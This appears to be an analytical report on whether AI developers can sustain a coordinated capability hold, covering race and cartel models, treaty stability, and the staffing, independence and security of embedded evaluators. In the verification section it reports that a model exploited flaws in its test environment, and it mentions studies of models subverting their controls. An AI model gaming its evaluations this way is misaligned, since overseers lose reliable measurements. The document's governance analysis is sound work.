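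Free riding is less of a problem for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, because a member that contributes less than the others lowers the level of the good for everyone, itself included. Hirshleifer reached this result in theory, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed it in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. This is only mildly reassuring for a hold, because a developer that breaks it loses some safety but also gains a lead over its rivals, which a simple weakest-link good doesn't offer.

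Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on the people who build and run them. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by making more effort than the least motivated member. Adding members does not change the reliability the group can sustain if they are all identical, but if they differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome, so reliability falls.

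Most of that fall can happen while the group is small. Suppose each developer loses between 1 and 2 units by holding back, with every value equally likely. The largest loss in the group averages 1.67 with two developers, 1.83 with five and 1.95 with twenty. Under this assumption, going from two developers to five raises that average more than adding the next fifteen does. If a few developers stood to lose far more than the rest, the largest loss would keep rising as the group grew.

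Unlike a weak link in a chain, a developer far behind the ceiling cannot break a hold soon. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind can race at full speed without adding to the risk until it catches up, and the leader can wait in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long catching up might take. In its scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows as it closes the gap and needs twelve months to reach a leader that has stopped. The scenario also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. If the follower complied for two years and then cheated, it would need only 5.74 months.

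Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, but they suggest that the compounding formula should count only developers that could reach the ceiling in a given period. Suppose five of twenty developers could reach the ceiling in the first year and all twenty could in the second, and each complies with probability 0.95 a year. The chance of no breach is 77% in the first year, 36% in the second, and 28% over both. If only the first five could ever reach the ceiling, the chance over both years would be 60%.

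### When developers' choices are linked

The assumption that developers act independently is strong, because they may face the same regulator, share investors or read the same alarming test results. For a given average reliability, such links usually make it more likely that all of them comply.

Suppose that each developer complies with probability 0.99 under good conditions, which hold 80% of the time. In the other 20%, a market boom tempts every developer to breach, and the probability falls to 0.79. Each developer's average probability of complying is still 0.95. The table compares this invented case with one where developers choose completely independently and one where they always make the same choice.

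| How choices are related (95% average reliability) | Two all comply | Five all comply | Twenty all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| Shared good and bad conditions | 91% | 82% | 66% |
| Always the same choice | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Shared conditions make a breach less likely, but it involves more developers when it happens. In a boom, about four of the twenty developers would break the hold at the same time, and an enforcer might not be able to deal with them all.

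However the developers' risks are linked, the chance that at least one of them breaches the hold is no higher than the sum of their individual chances and no lower than the chance for the least reliable developer. If each of twenty developers has a 1% chance, the total is between 1% and 20%, and it is about 18% if they act independently. If each developer's reliability stays the same, the risk therefore cannot grow faster than the number of developers.

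Fear of a common disaster could link developers' choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep racing if the danger is low, and racing stops being an equilibrium if it is high. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can result, depending on what each firm expects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends the idea to countries and finds that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing is best for a country even if its rival races. But the leader and the follower have different tipping points, so at some levels of risk the leader would pause while the follower kept trying to catch up.

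Shared rules link developers' choices only if they limit the behaviour that matters. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model of competing laboratories, the accord would not slow the race. He also finds that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so one developer's restraint has only a weak influence on the others.

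One developer's breach can also lead others to breach. If a single breach ends the hold, this does not affect the formula, because the formula already counts the first breach as failure. It matters if the others could contain one breach, for instance by stopping the offending training run. If each developer is 95% reliable and they choose independently, the chance of at most one breach is 98% for five developers and 74% for twenty, compared with 77% and 36% for no breach at all. A hold that can survive one breach is therefore less sensitive to the number of developers, but only if the others keep complying after they see it.

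### One unreliable member

When developers differ, the formula multiplies their individual probabilities of complying. If four developers comply with probability 0.99 and a fifth with probability 0.70, the chance that all five comply is 67%. For twenty developers at 0.99, it is 82%. The developer at 0.70 lowers the chance that all comply by as much as about 35 developers at 0.99 would.

Spreading enforcement evenly would therefore be a mistake. Making the four reliable developers perfect would raise the chance of no breach from 67% to only 70%, while bringing the fifth up to their standard would raise it to 95%. Expelling the fifth from the agreement would not help if it could still train a model above the ceiling. The number of members still matters when nobody knows in advance who is unreliable. If one developer in twenty is unreliable, a group of two has a 10% chance of including at least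 one, a group of five 23% and a group of twenty 64%.

Under the formula, each added developer lowers the chance of full compliance, with no threshold at which a hold suddenly becomes unworkable. If each developer is 95% reliable, going from two developers to three lowers the chance by 4.5 percentage points, while going from nineteen to twenty lowers it by 1.9. The chance falls below one half at fourteen developers, or at sixty-nine if each is 99% reliable.

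The chance that all developers comply would fall more sharply only if *p* itself fell as the group grew. If developers were 99% reliable in a group of five but 95% reliable in a group of twenty, that chance would fall from 95% to 36%. If they stayed 99% reliable, it would fall to 82%.

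## Does each developer have more reason to cheat when there are more of them?

Each developer would be less reliable in a larger group if having more rivals gave it more to gain from cheating, or less to lose. Economists have studied this question for price-fixing cartels, and their standard model is a good place to start.

### Sharing one market

Suppose *n* equal developers share a market worth 1 a month, so a developer that keeps the hold earns 1/*n* every month. A developer that breaks the hold takes the whole market for a month. The others then abandon the hold for good, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero.

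With *n* developers and a monthly discount factor of *d*, keeping the hold is worth 1/*n* + *d*/*n* + *d*²/*n* and so on to each developer, or 1/(*n*(1 − *d*)) in total. Breaking it is worth 1. A developer therefore keeps the hold if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two developers, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. Each developer must be more patient when there are more of them, because a cheater always gets the whole market while each developer's share under the hold gets smaller.

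If the others need *k* months to discover the breach, the cheater has the market to itself for those *k* months. That is worth (1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*), so the condition for keeping the hold becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The table shows the longest delay, in whole months, at which a developer still does better by keeping the hold.

| Developers | Lowest discount factor if the others react after one month | Longest delay at 0.99 a month | Longest delay at 0.95 a month |
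|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 68 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 22 months | 4 months |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5 months | 1 month |

A factor of 0.99 a month means that a developer values a profit a year away at about 89% of the same profit today, which is patient for a company in a fast-moving industry. The factor must also cover the chance that the hold ends for some other reason, such as an outsider overtaking the members. If a developer discounts at 0.99 and sees a 4% chance each month that the hold will end this way, it behaves as if its factor were 0.95.

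The tolerable delay in catching a cheat keeps shrinking as the number of developers grows, roughly in inverse proportion. Twenty developers need to catch a cheat about four times as fast as five do, and whether they can depends on monitoring.

### Where the market model fits AI badly

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a cheater takes the whole market. A developer that passes the ceiling would win customers, but many would be slow to switch, and it would need enough chips to serve them all. If cheating instead multiplies a developer's profit by *m* until the others react, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*m*, which does not depend on the number of developers. For example, if cheating doubles a developer's profit, the minimum discount factor is the same for two developers as for twenty.

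So the number of developers affects each one's reason to cheat only if small developers can multiply their profits more than large ones. They may be able to, since a company with half the market can at most double its share, while one with 5% could in principle grow twentyfold. But a small company is less likely to have the chips to grow that much. The effect of the number of developers is probably between zero and the table's figures.

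The assumed punishment is also too harsh. AI companies earned large revenues while racing in 2026, so a return to racing would not cut their profits to zero. If racing leaves each developer with half of what it earned under the hold, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − ½). With *d* at 0.99 a month, the tolerable delays fall to 40 months for two developers, 11 for five and 2 for twenty.

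Carrying out the punishment may be hard to justify as well. If one of twenty developers cheats, the model requires the other nineteen to start racing, which is what the hold was meant to prevent. They might prefer to overlook the breach and keep what remains of the agreement, and a developer that expects this has little reason to fear punishment. The threat is easier to believe with two developers, because after a breach there is no agreement left to save. Penalties aimed only at the cheater, such as fines or a loss of access to chips, would avoid this problem, but someone must be able to impose them.

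A cartel's members lose only money when their agreement collapses, while developers in a hold believe they could also cause a disaster if theirs collapses. Models of AI races differ mainly in how they represent that danger.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to create the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

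A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the teams differ in ability. When *μ* is large, ability decides the race rather than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

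When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival winning. It also adds *ε* to the chance of a disaster, but only if it wins, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. Below full safety, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

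Adding teams raises the danger because the gain from a shortcut stays the same, but each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. The number of teams appears in the formula only multiplied by enmity, so twenty teams with enmity of 0.25 are exactly as dangerous as five with enmity of 1.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a limit of 1. Weaker teams therefore cut more corners, and a strong enough team cuts none. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the second-place team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams join.

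The table applies these formulas to two kinds of race. In the hostile race, *μ* and *e* are both 1, so a reckless team can overtake a much more capable one. In the milder race, *μ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5.

| Race | What teams know | Disaster with two teams | With five | With twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Nothing | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Hostile | Own capability | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Hostile | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 95% |
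| Milder | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Milder | Own capability | 5% | 4% | 64% |
| Milder | Everyone's capability | 12% | 27% | 64% |

In the hostile race, the risk is already so high with two teams that adding eighteen more raises it only a little. In the milder race, the risk jumps between five teams and twenty. Where teams know nothing, the number of teams has no effect until *en* exceeds *μ*, and after that each added team raises the risk by less than the one before.

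The one exception to the rule that extra teams do harm occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. More teams can then make the race safer, as with the fall from 5% to 4%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the most helpful way to change their number, and think splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

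Teams in this model choose once, and they can't see or respond to a rival slowing down. The model therefore describes what happens without a hold, or after one collapses. If that outcome gets worse with more developers, each developer also has more to lose from a collapse. Each developer in a larger group could therefore be more tempted to cheat and also have more reason to want the agreement.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

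*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety line rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the line. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits forever. "Pacing" here means developing at speed *g*, along the safety line.

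Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Pacing together lowers their profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) but spares them the risk of disaster. To weigh this loss against that risk, Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising danger along the racing path into an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would be equally bad for a firm.

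If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), even two matched firms would rather race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible. A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because it does not benefit from a slower rival. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing no matter what is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two cut-offs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

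Fudenberg and Koh's worked case sets *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at ½, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. One firm starts on the safety line with a small lead. It gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows until its rival draws level and the rival keeps racing. Slowing down alone lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make the firm race.

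If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The possible gain is nearly five times the possible loss, so the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will follow. Suppose there were more developers with the same payoffs, each rival decided independently, and slowing down worked only if they all followed. The leader would then need to be 64% confident in each of four rivals, or 91% confident in each of nineteen. In this calculation, each developer has to trust the others more in a bigger group, though the temptation to cheat is no larger.

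Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the risk above the line is constant at 0.9 and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cut-offs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing regardless of what the rival does stops being an equilibrium. Pacing is also easier when the risk is higher or firms are more patient. So a hold that speeds up alignment research also gives its members more reason to stay in it.

### How much hidden development a pair can tolerate

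In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new models become visible to its rival only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races throughout the delay gains a lead that is permanent by the time its rival reacts. Both firms pace only because each expects the other to race forever after discovering a breach.

The effect of the delay again depends on the danger. Pacing fails however short the delay if the danger is below the lower cut-off, and holds however long the delay if it is above the upper one. Between the cut-offs, pacing holds up to the delay at which secretly racing and honestly pacing are worth the same to a developer.

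With a constant risk above the safety line and the parameters of the worked case, we can solve for the longest detection delay the firms can tolerate. The model doesn't measure time in calendar units, so we express the delay as the extra profit from the hidden lead, compared with having a level rival. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms can tolerate a delay that allows a lead worth about 4%. At 0.75 the figure is 14%, and at 0.9 it is 36%. Firms that take the danger more seriously can therefore tolerate much weaker monitoring. Racing together remains an equilibrium at every delay, so good monitoring makes pacing possible but cannot guarantee it.

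Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator. This looks like the opposite of the advice from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the risk is always lowest when no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities.

### Does information help or hurt?

The two models conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams learn how strong everyone is before making their only choice. A leader that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate. Nothing anyone learns can make a rival slow down, because no team gets to choose again.

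In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has kept its pace, and they can respond, so each firm can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Without such information, a threat to retaliate after a breach means little.

Developers in a hold would face both effects. If an evaluator reports only that all members are below the ceiling, the report supports restraint and gives nobody a reason to hurry. If it also publishes a ranking that shows two developers almost level, each may use the hold to prepare to sprint once it ends. An evaluator could avoid most of this pressure by reporting compliance and keeping detailed scores confidential, but members might not accept the finding without seeing the evidence.

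Having less information does not always lower the risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, *μ* of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in an earlier model, that more information about behaviour can also backfire. Two firms race until each chooses to stop permanently. Each learns of the other's stop after a random delay and fears that the other may be a type that never stops. To cooperate, one firm can stop alone and hope that the other follows when it finds out, or both can stop on an agreed date.

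Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop alone, because the rival will follow sooner. But it undermines an agreed stopping date, since a firm loses little by continuing briefly to see whether its rival has really stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The agreed date works if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, and stopping alone works if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those figures neither works, and both firms race until a disaster occurs. When trust is this low, improving monitoring from poor to moderate could therefore make things worse.

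The 8% figure is low because the example is so dangerous. The expected time to disaster is one unit, and the firms value profits far into the future, so even a small chance of cooperation is worth a lot. With less danger, a firm would need to trust its rival much more.

### From two players to many

Most of these models have exactly two players, including both of Fudenberg and Koh's and the game between states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also concentrates on two main actors, the United States and China. A two-player model can't directly show what happens with five or twenty players, though some can be extended.

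One result in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms. When firms immediately see each other's actions, they stop at or before the point where a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rivals stood still. If all but one have stopped at that point, the last firm stops too. The second-to-last firm can therefore safely stop before the last one does, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm.

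The technology level beyond which firms won't race rises as firms are added. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has two firms competing for shares of a prize. If we extend it to *n* firms, the part of each firm's incentive that comes from rivalry is proportional to 1 − 1/*n*. With one set of the paper's parameters, firms race no further than a level of 3.5 if there are two, 4.3 if there are five and 4.6 if there are twenty. The rates of disaster at those levels are 0.8, 1.1 and 1.25. Most of the increase occurs by the time there are five firms. But this reasoning assumes that every firm sees each stop immediately and trusts the others to reason the same way, which is a strong assumption for twenty firms.

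In the moratorium game, two states either pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% risk of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the cost of losing control on the same scale. Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible. The paper's formulas then imply that a state will keep a joint pause only if *C* is at least 1.6, and will pause against a rival that races only if *C* is at least 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

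With twice as much uncertainty, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting becomes less likely to decide the race. If one state instead has a clear lead of 0.2 on the model's scale of capability, slightly more than a rival can gain by racing, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tentatively suggests, based on Armstrong and colleagues' results, that extra players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but leaves a version with more players to future work. A simple extension supports this suggestion. If *n* equal states compete under the same rule for who wins, a joint pause holds only if *C* is at least 1.6 for two states, 3.1 for five and 3.9 for twenty. This minimum never exceeds 4.2, however many states there are.

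The fraction 1 − 1/*n* appears in this calculation too. One of *n* equal competitors already expects to win 1/*n* of the prize, so cheating can gain it at most the rest. Whether the temptation levels off as *n* grows depends on what the cheater stands to lose. In the market model, it risks its own share of the profits, which shrinks as the group grows, so the ratio of gain to loss rises without limit. In the moratorium game, it risks a catastrophe that is as bad for one state among twenty as for one of two, so the ratio levels off as the gain approaches its maximum.

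Companies may fit the market model better than states do. A board that thinks mainly about profit would weigh a disaster by the profits it destroys, so a company with a small share of the market would have less to lose. But managers would lose far more than their company's market share in a disaster that killed them and their families.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes up. Each firm decides once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

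In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size. Beyond that size, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* cites Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Past the critical size, every firm would be better off if nobody raced, so a hold would benefit firms most when the pressure against it is greatest.

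The model also has an encouraging result for holds that start with one company. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. But it is difficult to make that commitment convincing when outsiders cannot see what the firm is training.

### Why treaties tend to stay small

The analysis so far has assumed that a developer can cheat on an agreement but can't refuse to join it. The economist Scott Barrett studied the decision to join in his work on environmental treaties in the 1990s. In his model nobody can force a country to sign, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

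In a simple model, twenty developers each choose how much restraint to provide. Each developer gains 1 from every unit anyone provides and loses half the square of the amount it provides itself. A developer acting alone provides one unit. Members of an agreement take each other's benefits into account, so in an agreement with *k* members each provides *k* units.

With no agreement, each of twenty developers gets a payoff of 19.5. If all twenty sign, each gets 200, but a developer that leaves gets 361.5, because it still benefits from the other nineteen's restraint while holding back very little itself. Developers keep leaving for this reason until three are left in the agreement. Each of those three gets 21.5 and would get the same by leaving. The stable agreement also has three members when there are five developers, and when there are only two, both sign.

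When one member leaves, each remaining member provides one unit less, which is too mild a punishment to hold a large group together. Barrett found that large agreements can be stable under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when cooperation achieves little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

In this model, each member's restraint adds to the total, so three members do some good whatever the others do. A hold is a weakest-link good, meaning it works only if every developer stays below the ceiling, so a developer that leaves and passes the ceiling also destroys its own safety. If a developer would gain 5 from passing the ceiling and lose 100 in a catastrophe, it will stay if passing the ceiling adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of other members, so an agreement among all twenty can be stable.

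The same feature makes partial agreements fragile. Once one developer has passed the ceiling, the others gain little safety by staying below it and may as well race. When the catastrophe would be shared, the result therefore tends to be either an agreement that includes nearly everyone who could reach the ceiling or no agreement at all, rather than Barrett's small, stable coalition.

Barrett later extended his work to climate tipping points and found that it matters whether countries know where the threshold lies. If they do, each country can see that its own extra emissions would push the climate past the threshold, so a treaty only has to coordinate them. If they don't, a little more pollution adds only a little risk, and the incentive to free-ride returns. Experiments can test whether real groups behave this way.

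AI developers do not know what level of capability is dangerous. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin anywhere within *R* points above the ceiling, a developer gains 1 from each point it advances, and each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe. Advancing one more point adds a 1/*R* risk of catastrophe, so a developer that counts only its own loss keeps going if *R* is more than 100. A group of *n* developers would lose 100*n* in total, so it would want the developer to stop unless *R* is more than 100*n*, even if the advance does the others no other harm. For two developers, individual and group interests conflict when *R* is between 100 and 200. The range is 100 to 500 for five developers and 100 to 2,000 for twenty. Research that narrows down where the danger begins makes a hold easier to keep, and a larger group may need more of it.

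## How do the costs of monitoring and verification grow with the number of developers?

If the market model is right, a group of twenty developers has to detect cheating about four times as fast as a group of five. The cost of doing so depends partly on what inspectors look at and how often, but mostly on who does the inspecting.

### Mutual inspection or a single inspector

If every developer insists on checking every other developer itself, a group of *n* developers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relationships to manage, or the 190 pairs already counted for twenty developers. If they all accept the same inspector, there are only *n*.

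The number of inspections is twice the number of pairs, because each side of a pair inspects the other. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access that its own risk assessors have (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Using that as a rough guide to team size, the table is based on six people per inspection.

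| Developers | Teams if everyone inspects everyone | Staff | Teams with one inspector | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 120 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 380 | 2,280 | 20 | 120 |

Monitoring costs grow faster with the number of developers when developers inspect each other than when one central body inspects them all. If every inspection team is the same size, the two arrangements cost the same with two developers. With twenty, mutual inspection needs 380 teams and central inspection needs 20, so mutual inspection takes nineteen times as many people. Each company would also have teams from nineteen rivals in its offices.

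There are cheaper arrangements between these extremes. If the American and Chinese governments each ran an inspectorate and both visited all twenty developers, they would need 40 teams, or 240 people. The cost would still grow in proportion to the number of developers, multiplied by the number of parties that refuse to rely on anyone else's inspectors. That second number could stay at two however many developers there are.

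### What the inspector needs

The saving is real only if each member accepts the inspector's findings instead of doing its own inspections. The inspector therefore needs enough access to know what members are doing, enough independence that every member believes its findings, and a way to protect members' trade secrets.

The closest thing to such an inspector in 2026 is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them, and by mid-November both had begun to do so.

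Anthropic's arrangement goes further. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR's team has company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use. Employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

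These terms are new. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

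OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

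Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks this falls well short of employee-like access. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

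For a capability hold, the scope of an assessment matters more than the chat logs. An assessor who studies one training run chosen by the company cannot tell whether another is under way elsewhere. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what an inspector enforcing a hold would have to check.

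The evaluators are also not fully independent. Reuters points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, which Anthropic named as an evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Two competing American companies might still accept the same assessor, but a Chinese developer would have more reason to object to an American nonprofit, however it was funded.

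Trade secrets are harder to handle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. In a hold, those other developers are the members who need convincing. They would have to trust the inspector's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence, however well staffed the inspectorate was.

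A single inspector also holds every company's secrets. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If an inspector of twenty companies suffered a worse breach, one intruder could take the secrets of all twenty. A single inspector is still safer than mutual inspection, which exposes each company's secrets to nineteen rivals by design, but the inspector's security has to match the value of everything it knows.

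### When the evidence is there and people still disagree

An inspector with access still has to judge whether a developer is complying. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how the two sides can reach different judgments even when they cooperate and look at the same material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a hold's ceiling had been set at that threshold, an inspector and a company could have honestly disagreed about whether the company had breached it.

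The measurements can be ambiguous. METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR estimated the horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. If a hold had capped the horizon at 24 hours, the model would have been well under the cap or far over it, depending on how those attempts were scored.

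Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A hold would be somewhat easier to verify, since "we have trained nothing above this level" is a more definite claim than "our model is safe". It would still need an agreed test, and the members would have to write the rule for cases like GPT-5.6 Sol before the first dispute.

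### Are there enough evaluators?

Six outside organisations evaluate Anthropic and OpenAI under the two programmes. METR works in both and is the only one with the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. The public terms account for twelve embedded people, six from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI. Goodfire, Transluce and METR's work at OpenAI add an unstated number.

If each company needed six evaluators, five developers would require 30 and twenty would require 120. Tom's Guide reports an estimate from the documentary *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety. By that estimate, inspecting twenty developers would take more than half the field. The estimate is probably too low, but only some people in the field are evaluators, and the companies they inspect also recruit from it.

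Money is less of a constraint. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it takes longer to find people who can tell when a model is deceiving its testers and who have no stake in the companies. Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further. For example, Goodfire turned down an OpenAI offer that would have valued it at more than $5 billion, according to a report that thezvi cites. Accepting would have removed one of the six.

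With lighter inspections, the same number of inspectors can cover many more developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks to do the same. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At three to six person-weeks per company, testing twenty companies once would take one to two and a half person-years, compared with 120 for permanent teams.

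The size of the staffing problem depends on how thorough the members want inspections to be. On a short visit, an inspector can examine the systems a company shows that day, but enforcing a hold also requires detecting a training run that may start the following week, so evaluators want to stay on site.

### What happens when auditors multiply

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of its scheme, each of which spreads the cost of checking differently. In the voluntary version, nobody monitors by default, so checking costs almost nothing however many developers there are, but the public learns only what developers or their employees reveal. When developers sign a pausing agreement, each has a reason to check the rest, so they tend to inspect one another. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of experts that found little support for laboratories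 scrutinising one another.

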